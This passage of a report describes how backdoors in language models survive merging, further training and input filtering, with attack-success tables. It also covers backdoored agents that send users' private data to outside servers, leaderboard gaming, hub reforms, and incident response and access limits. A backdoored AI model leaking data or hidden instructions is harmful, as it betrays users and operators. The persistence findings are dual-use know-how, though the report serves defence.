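| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
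| An inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with one answer | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column is above zero because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake. Judged against that column, the average of six removed most of the backdoors' effect. It was also slightly more accurate on ordinary reviews, at 92.9%, than the backdoored models, which averaged 92.4%.

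The clean model's errors also explain an apparently poor result on OLID, a dataset for detecting offensive language. Average attack success fell only from 96.8% to 50.5%, but a clean model already gave the attacker's answer 42.4% of the time.

Merging with one clean model is often not enough to remove a backdoor. When Arora and colleagues averaged the model containing the rare-word backdoor with one clean model trained on different film reviews, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on restaurant and shop reviews, lowered this to 13.1%. Merging also worked less well when the backdoored model had trained for longer. When it had made nine passes through the data and the clean model had made three, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time.

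Dilution is of limited use because all the models must share an architecture and a task. A company that had three other contract models it trusted could merge those and leave out the doubtful one.

The backdoors in these tests were also not designed to survive merging. BadMerging, which was, succeeded 84% of the time when merged with nine clean models for the same task. Merge Hijacking, also designed for merging, still succeeded 100% of the time as Yuan and colleagues increased the number of merged tasks from two to six. Dilution may therefore protect a company whose supplier unknowingly trained on a poisoned public dataset, but not one whose supplier designed a backdoor to survive merging.

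### Repairs that failed or only partly worked

A developer can also try to repair the model after merging, or filter what goes in and out of it. Yuan and colleagues tried three such methods on a merged Llama-3-8B model with the Merge Hijacking backdoor:

- Paraphrasing uses another language model to reword each input, which may remove the trigger.
- CleanGen compares each word or part of a word that the model is about to write with the prediction of a reference model. If the suspect model is far more confident, CleanGen uses the reference model's choice.
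- Fine-pruning trains the model further on clean examples and then removes some of its weights. Here it used 100 clean examples from each of the three tasks and removed 20% of the weights in each layer.

| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Average accuracy on the three tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 38% to 45% | 81.3% → 80.0% |
| CleanGen, backdoor writes a fixed word | 0% | 81.3% → 60.5% |
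| CleanGen, backdoor gives the wrong permitted answer | 70% to 72% | 81.0% → 65.9% |
| Further training only | 100% | 81.3% → 81.1% |
| Further training and pruning | 100% | 81.3% → 80.8% |

The attack succeeded on at least 95% of triggered inputs before each repair. Paraphrasing preserved accuracy but required a second model, and it often left enough of the trigger for the attack to work. CleanGen blocked the fixed word completely because that word was never a normal answer. When the malicious output was one of the task's two permitted answers, it looked much less suspicious, and CleanGen usually failed to block it. CleanGen also replaced many correct answers, perhaps because the reference model had been trained to sort news articles and was poor at the three tasks.

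Further training on data without the trigger does little to change how a model responds to the trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and websites. The backdoored agents sent users' private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared. After further training on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks. On web-browsing tasks it succeeded every time, even after training on a cleaned version of the poisoned dataset.

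These agents had learned the backdoor from data in which 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor learned with 5% poisoning also persisted through reinforcement learning on clean tasks. After three passes through 200 tasks, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success had fallen only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent was rewarded only for completing the task, so nothing in the training discouraged the hidden behaviour.

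Clean training weakened the backdoor more in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), where the length of the input triggered the model to reveal the operator's hidden instructions. The attacker trained the model on programming tasks. After further training on sorting news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so its accuracy would not have alerted a new owner.

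Filtering the input did not help much against this trigger either. Wen and colleagues tried ONION, which deletes words that look out of place. With ONION at its strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The small drop in the success rate came from deletions that left some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor.

### Why the final model needs its own tests

Merging, further training and compression all change a model's weights, so a test done before one of these steps applies to a different model. For example, Chen and colleagues built a backdoor designed to appear only after merging. When they tried to repair the malicious model by fine-tuning it before the merge, the training activated the backdoor early, and the merged model inherited it. They recommend checking for backdoors and treating them both before and after merging.

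Compression by quantization can in principle have a similar effect, because it rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 becomes 0.2. Rounding can therefore widen small differences between two models, and many small changes within one model can add up to a change in its answers. An attacker who knows the rounding rule could choose weights that make the model behave well before rounding and badly afterwards. The developer should test the compressed file that the product will use.

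Monitoring tools may also need adjusting after each step. Boisvert and colleagues applied the weight-comparison method of Zhong and Raghunathan to their agents after clean training. It flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary customer-service tasks and all ordinary web-browsing tasks because the text used to set its normal ranges differed too much from the agents' work.

### Comparing merges with and without the doubtful model

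Merging needs no training, so a developer can cheaply make a second version without the doubtful model and compare the two. The company with the doubtful contract model could proceed like this:

1. Record the exact version of every model, the merging method and the coefficients.
2. Make one merge with the contract model and one without it, and keep everything else the same. In a plain average of three models, leaving one out would raise the others' coefficients from 1/3 to 1/2. Putting the unchanged base model in its place keeps them at 1/3. TIES needs extra care, because removing a model can also change which of the other models' weight changes it keeps.
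3. If possible, make a third merge with a trusted contract model, even a weak one. This helps separate the normal effects of learning about contracts from anything peculiar to the doubtful model.
4. Give all the merges the same prompts, with random variation in the answers turned off. Include ordinary questions for every task, harmful requests, and any possible triggers that a scanner has suggested.
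5. Vary the length of the prompts and conversations. One of the backdoors that Wen and colleagues built leaked the conversation in 1% of trials shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700.
6. Compare the answers prompt by prompt, and read those that differ.
7. Repeat the comparison after compression or further training, treating all the merges in the same way.

Here are invented results. A scanner had listed one odd phrase as a possible trigger, and the last row uses it.

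| Test | Prompts | Without the contract model | With it | With a trusted substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract questions answered correctly | 1,000 | 710 | 840 | 770 |
| Texts translated correctly | 1,000 | 789 | 782 | 786 |
| Harmful requests answered | 500 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Harmful requests answered when the phrase is added | 500 | 15 | 205 | 14 |

The gain on contracts is what the company wanted. The loss of seven correct translations could be chance. Suppose that only the merge with the contract model got 30 of the texts right, and only the merge without it got 37 others right. The two merges then differ on 67 texts, and the z-value of the difference is

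> z = (37 − 30) / √67 ≈ 0.9

which is well below the usual threshold of about 2.

The result in the last row is far beyond what chance would explain. Contract training in general is an unlikely cause, because the trusted substitute does not have the same effect. The company should reject the contract model, although the result does not prove that its publisher planted anything deliberately.

The result also doesn't prove that the contract model causes the behaviour by itself. In the attack that Li and colleagues describe, models that are safe separately become dangerous when merged, so removing any essential one could make the behaviour disappear. The company can check this by leaving out only the translation model, then only the summarising model. If the behaviour disappears in either test, it probably depends on a combination of models.

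If the phrase had made no difference, the company would have learned only that the phrase was probably not a trigger. Without the scanner's suggestion, the company would have had only the first three rows, which look harmless. Suppose it reads the answers to 500 varied prompts and finds no harmful answers unique to the merge with the contract model. By the rule of three, such answers could still occur on up to 0.6% of similar prompts, and this limit does not apply to prompts that contain an untested trigger.

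Two merges can also behave alike because they share a fault. The trigger may exploit the base model, or another contributor's model may contain the same backdoor, so removing one copy leaves the other. If both merges answer harmful requests unusually often, the company should run the same prompts on the base model and on each of the remaining components.

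## What hubs and leaderboards can change, and how to respond to a bad model

A developer who tests a model carefully protects only the users of their own products. They can't keep a public leaderboard's questions secret or warn everyone else who has merged the same model, but the people who run leaderboards and hubs can do more about both problems. Their reforms could make a malicious model harder to promote and easier to withdraw. A well-made one could still get through, so developers also need a plan in case they find one in use.

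### What leaderboards can change

After their TrojanClimb experiments with poisoned models, Suri and colleagues proposed several remedies. The table covers the main ones.

| Remedy | What becomes harder for an attacker | Cost in openness | Who does something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep most test questions private | Raising a score by training on the test | Outsiders cannot check the scores themselves | GAIA and SEAL have separate validation and test sets |
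| Verify submitters and voters | Using throwaway accounts to submit a model or vote for it | Contributors give up some anonymity | The Open LLM Leaderboard required a login, GAIA has stricter checks, and BigCodeBench examines unverified users' models differently |
| Run a trusted ranking beside an open one | Recognising one's own model by sending it chosen prompts | Only verified users affect the official ranking | Suri and colleagues name nobody |
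| Attach security flags that the owner cannot hide | Keeping users after somebody reports a problem | False reports can harm an honest publisher | Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard marked discussions "FLAG" |

GAIA tests AI assistants, SEAL is a group of leaderboards run by the company Scale AI, and BigCodeBench tests programming.

Under the first remedy, the operator would publish a small set of questions, hold back a second set to catch cheating, and calculate the official score from a larger confidential set that trusted auditors could inspect. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 published questions correctly, but only 110 of 200 unpublished ones of the same difficulty. The z-value of the difference is

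> z = (0.75 − 0.55) / √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 4.2

which is too large to be a plausible accident. The operator would have good reason to suspect that the publisher trained the model on the published questions.

Private questions make it harder for a poisoned model to rank high, but few leaderboards that anyone can enter use them. Of the 24 leaderboards that Suri and colleagues compared, only the UGI Leaderboard for language models had both private questions and open submission. The other six with private data, including SEAL, accepted no submissions, which keeps out honest newcomers as well as attackers.

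Verifying voters helps only if accounts are hard to obtain, and Suri and colleagues note that Hugging Face accounts are easy to create. If a leaderboard allows each account 20 votes a day, an attacker needs just 15 accounts to cast 2,000 votes in a week. The fake Privacy Filter had likes from 657 accounts with apparently auto-generated names, enough to cast about 92,000 votes in a week under the same limit. Suri and colleagues also suggest watching for prompts that repeatedly lead to votes for the same model, as the voting site Chatbot Arena already does.

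A trusted ranking would use prompts that the operator chooses and soon replaces, so an attacker could not train a model to reveal its identity when answering them. Users could still try their own prompts on the open ranking. If a model did much better on the open ranking than on the trusted one, the operator would know to look for organised voting.

Security flags are the only remedy in the table that would help after someone finds a rare trigger. Users can report a problem in the discussions on a model's Hugging Face page, but the owner can close the report, and visitors then have to look through closed discussions to see it. Even open reports are easy to miss. Several users complained that PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for unsafe prompts, marked most content as unsafe, and Suri and colleagues point out that a new user might never read those complaints. The researchers want a prominent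 warning when people browse or download the model. Someone other than the owner would have to decide when to remove the warning, and the owner would need a way to appeal, since a competitor could file a false report.

### What hubs can change

Hugging Face verifies organisations but lets any member publish a model. Requiring proof of identity from everyone would make imitation harder and give investigators a name to trace. It would not stop a dishonest publisher willing to use a real or stolen identity.

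Hugging Face's recent changes mostly protect genuine accounts from theft. Its *Changelog* (2026) announced in June that publishers could upload models from automated build systems without storing an access key there. A later edition announced passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or security key instead of a password.

Signatures remain optional on Hugging Face. Cohere signs all the Command models it hosts there, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how any user can sign an individual change, which the hub then marks as "verified". By contrast, NVIDIA puts a "Signed" badge on the page and version history of signed models in its own catalogue. A hub that displayed signatures by default should also name the signer, because a valid signature from an unknown account gives little assurance.

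The hub could test whether a model comes from its claimed base without any extra work from contributors, because it already has the weights. Even a crude test would expose some fakes. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported a wave of imitations of Alibaba's Qwen2, and one of the most popular contained no neural network. In May 2026 the hub added a filter that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy. The filter makes original models easier to find, but it relies on publishers to declare the base model, so a publisher who leaves that out could probably get a fine-tune past the filter.

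Lineage tests miss some true claims, so the hub should label a failed test "not confirmed" rather than "false". Developers have published more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). A test with 85% recall would miss about 25,500 of them.

Hugging Face already shows some results from third parties. Since October 2025 its file pages have included scan results from VirusTotal (2025), with a link to the full report. These scans look for malware and do not test how a model behaves. In February 2026 Hugging Face began letting users submit benchmark results for other people's models. It could display behavioural audits in a similar way, provided that a model's owner could not remove an unwelcome audit and each audit named the version it covered.

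Warning users of derived models would fill the largest gap, and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced any such warnings by late 2026. The hub could write to the owner of every repository that declares a malicious model as its parent, and to the owners of models derived from those. These messages would not reach the owners of undeclared descendants or people who downloaded the files without an account. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* points out that people can download most models that way. Software that loads models could reach more of these users by checking a public list of withdrawn versions each time it starts.

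### The case against stricter gates

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's director of public policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access. Clubic reports her view that openness makes such a community both a target and unique. If only verified members could publish, independent researchers and hobbyists would find it harder to take part. Hugging Face has instead extended its monitoring, tightened its network controls and begun replacing administrators' access keys more often. Solaiman acknowledges that some platforms cannot afford these measures.

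Screening every upload would also delay honest users. Hugging Face gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly 6,600 a day. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 66 false alarms a day. If each alarm took an hour to check, eight or nine reviewers could clear them, so screening new uploads is more practical than investigating every alarm on the models already there. But attackers can make a harmless model malicious in a later update, so the hub would have to screen updates too.

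Badges can make users less careful. Hugging Face uses "verified" both for an organisation whose identity it has confirmed and for a signed change to a repository, and neither use means that anyone has checked for a backdoor. A badge for passing an audit would be even easier to mistake for a guarantee. It would help to show the audit's date, its tests and what they could not detect, although many visitors would read only the badge.

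Determined attackers may also adapt to the gates better than hobbyists do. Most of the fake game-cheat pages that JFrog found belonged to accounts about a year old, so a waiting period for new accounts would not have stopped them. According to TechRadar, the researchers think the attackers expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and prepared the next one in advance.

It is also unclear whether a hub would enforce stricter rules evenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left plenty of others. A new owner may also change the policy. Mint reports in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face should close in the first half of 2027, and that the US Department of Justice is investigating its effect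 on competition.

These objections are strongest against rules that block publication. They are much weaker against testing declared base models, preserving security reports, and warning the owners of derived models, because these measures still let small contributors publish without asking permission.

### When a model in use proves malicious

A developer who learns that a model in use is malicious should first limit the damage and then work out how far the model has spread:

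1. Take the model out of service, and cancel every password and access key it could have read.
2. Save the model, its hashes, the merge recipes and the logs somewhere isolated before deleting anything.
3. List every copy, merge, adapter and compressed version that contains it.
4. Put back an earlier version of the product that does not contain the model.
5. Search the logs for what the model did and whom it affected.
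6. Rebuild the merge without the model, and repeat the tests on the result.
7. Notify the hub, customers and anyone who may have built on the model.

Malicious code requires further steps. 黃 advises anyone who has run a suspicious command from one of the infected GGUF models to disconnect the computer, reinstall its system and change passwords from a clean device. Reinstallation is unnecessary if the model had a backdoor in its weights but only returned text.

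Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories in that case by 29 November, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. The file had a different name but the same hash as the malicious one, so a company should search its computers by hash as well as by name. Merging or compressing a model changes the hash, so a hash search finds only exact copies.

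An earlier version may not be clean either. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that in two of those repositories, the attacker planted the Windows program before altering the chat template. A user who went back to the version just before the template change would still have had the program. The safe choice is a version of the product from before the model was first added.

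The developer also needs a private copy of that version, because a commit hash only identifies the files and can't restore them. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* notes that developers may be unable to download a model again once a hub removes it.

If investigators know the trigger, they can search the logged prompts for it. Otherwise, they can run the logged prompts through the old merge and a clean one, then read the answers that differ. Suppose a firm has logged 20,000 contract questions and the answers differ on 600. Lawyers can read those 600 and contact the affected clients. Both methods work only if the firm kept the prompts. Because the prompts may be confidential, the firm should decide beforehand how long to store them and who may read them.

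Hugging Face accepts security reports at security@huggingface.co. A useful report includes the repository, commit hash, file hashes and a way to reproduce the behaviour. The developer should at first share the trigger only with the hub and affected companies, because anyone who saw it published could use it against systems that still run the model. A public warning can name the affected versions without giving the trigger or accusing the publisher.

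### A component that passed through two merges

Suppose a company merges a contract model and a translation model, both made from Llama-3.1-8B, with a coefficient of 0.5 each, and publishes the result as its "legal merge". Another team then combines the legal merge with a summarising model, using coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, to make an "office merge". The company later discovers that the contract model has a backdoor.

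The contract model's coefficient in the office merge is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the whole merge is

> office merge = base + 0.3 × contract task vector + 0.3 × translation task vector + 0.4 × summarising task vector

BadMerging succeeded on about 98% of triggered images at a coefficient of 0.3, so a second merge may not remove the backdoor. The office merge's model card names only the legal merge and the summarising model, so anyone who searches model cards for the contract model's name will miss the office merge.

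| Affected model | How the company can find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the contract model | Search for the file hash | Isolate one as evidence and delete the rest |
| Legal merge | Its merge recipe | Withdraw it and warn its users |
| Office merge | Its recipe, followed back through the legal merge's | Take it out of service and rebuild it |
| Compressed office merge in the product | The company's build records | Replace it with a compressed copy of the rebuilt merge |
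| A stranger's fine-tune of the legal merge | The hub's family tree, if the stranger declared the parent | Ask the owner and the hub to warn users |

Removing the whole legal merge would also remove the translation skill. The company can instead go back to the original models and calculate base + 0.3 × translation + 0.4 × summarising. Subtracting 0.3 × the contract task vector from the uncompressed office merge gives the same weights, apart from rounding. The company can subtract exactly because it has the malicious model, whereas the defence in *Backdoor Vectors* has to estimate the backdoor. Subtraction fails if either merge used TIES or if anyone trained the model further. The company must then redo the merges and any further training without the contract model.

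A merge with no recipe is harder to trace. An ordinary lineage test would show only that it came from Llama, as the clean models did. The company could compare the unknown merge's task vector with the contract model's. If the three original task vectors are equally long and unrelated in direction, the cosine similarity for the office merge should be

> 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.51

In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, task vectors for different tasks had an average score of 0.042. A score near 0.5 would therefore justify a closer look, although a harmless model trained on similar contracts might also score well above zero.

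### Limiting what a deployed model can reach

Checks make it less likely that a malicious model gets into a product, and limiting the model's access reduces the harm it can do if it gets through. These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger, because they apply to everything the model does.

| What the contract model can do | Worst likely result if its backdoor activates |
|---|---|
| Return text to a lawyer who reviews it | A wrong answer that the lawyer may catch |
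| Read every client's files and send email | Confidential files sent to an outsider |
| Run commands on a server that holds the company's access keys | Stolen keys and damage to other systems |

A model that answers questions about one contract needs access only to that contract. The company can run it on a machine without access keys, allow connections only to the few services it needs, and have a person approve any email or command. The backdoored agents that Boisvert and colleagues tested sent private information to an outside server, which a strict list of permitted addresses would have blocked.

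Restrictions on the model have to come from the surrounding system, because a backdoor can make the model ignore a prompt instruction not to reveal secrets. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) showed that a model can be trained to steal a secret even from an environment with almost no internet access. The network rules should therefore cover every kind of traffic, but it is safest to keep secrets off the machine entirely.

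The software that loads models can also have security flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a library for image generators that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Loading the repository on an isolated machine would have left little for that code to steal.

If a model does need a key, it should work for only one service, expire soon and have a spending limit. In October 2026, thieves took developers' OpenAI and Anthropic keys from the programming service OpenCode, and Clubic reports that several owners were billed for requests they had not made. Hugging Face's service accounts, introduced in June 2026 for large organisations, let an administrator give each automated task only the permissions it needs. For example, a server that only downloads models should not be able to upload them.

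The company should store the logs where the model cannot alter them. It can also leave a decoy key on the machine. No legitimate program uses this key, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm.

None of these limits corrects a false answer. Even without a network connection, the contract model can mislead a client by labeling an unenforceable clause enforceable, so a lawyer still has to read the clause.
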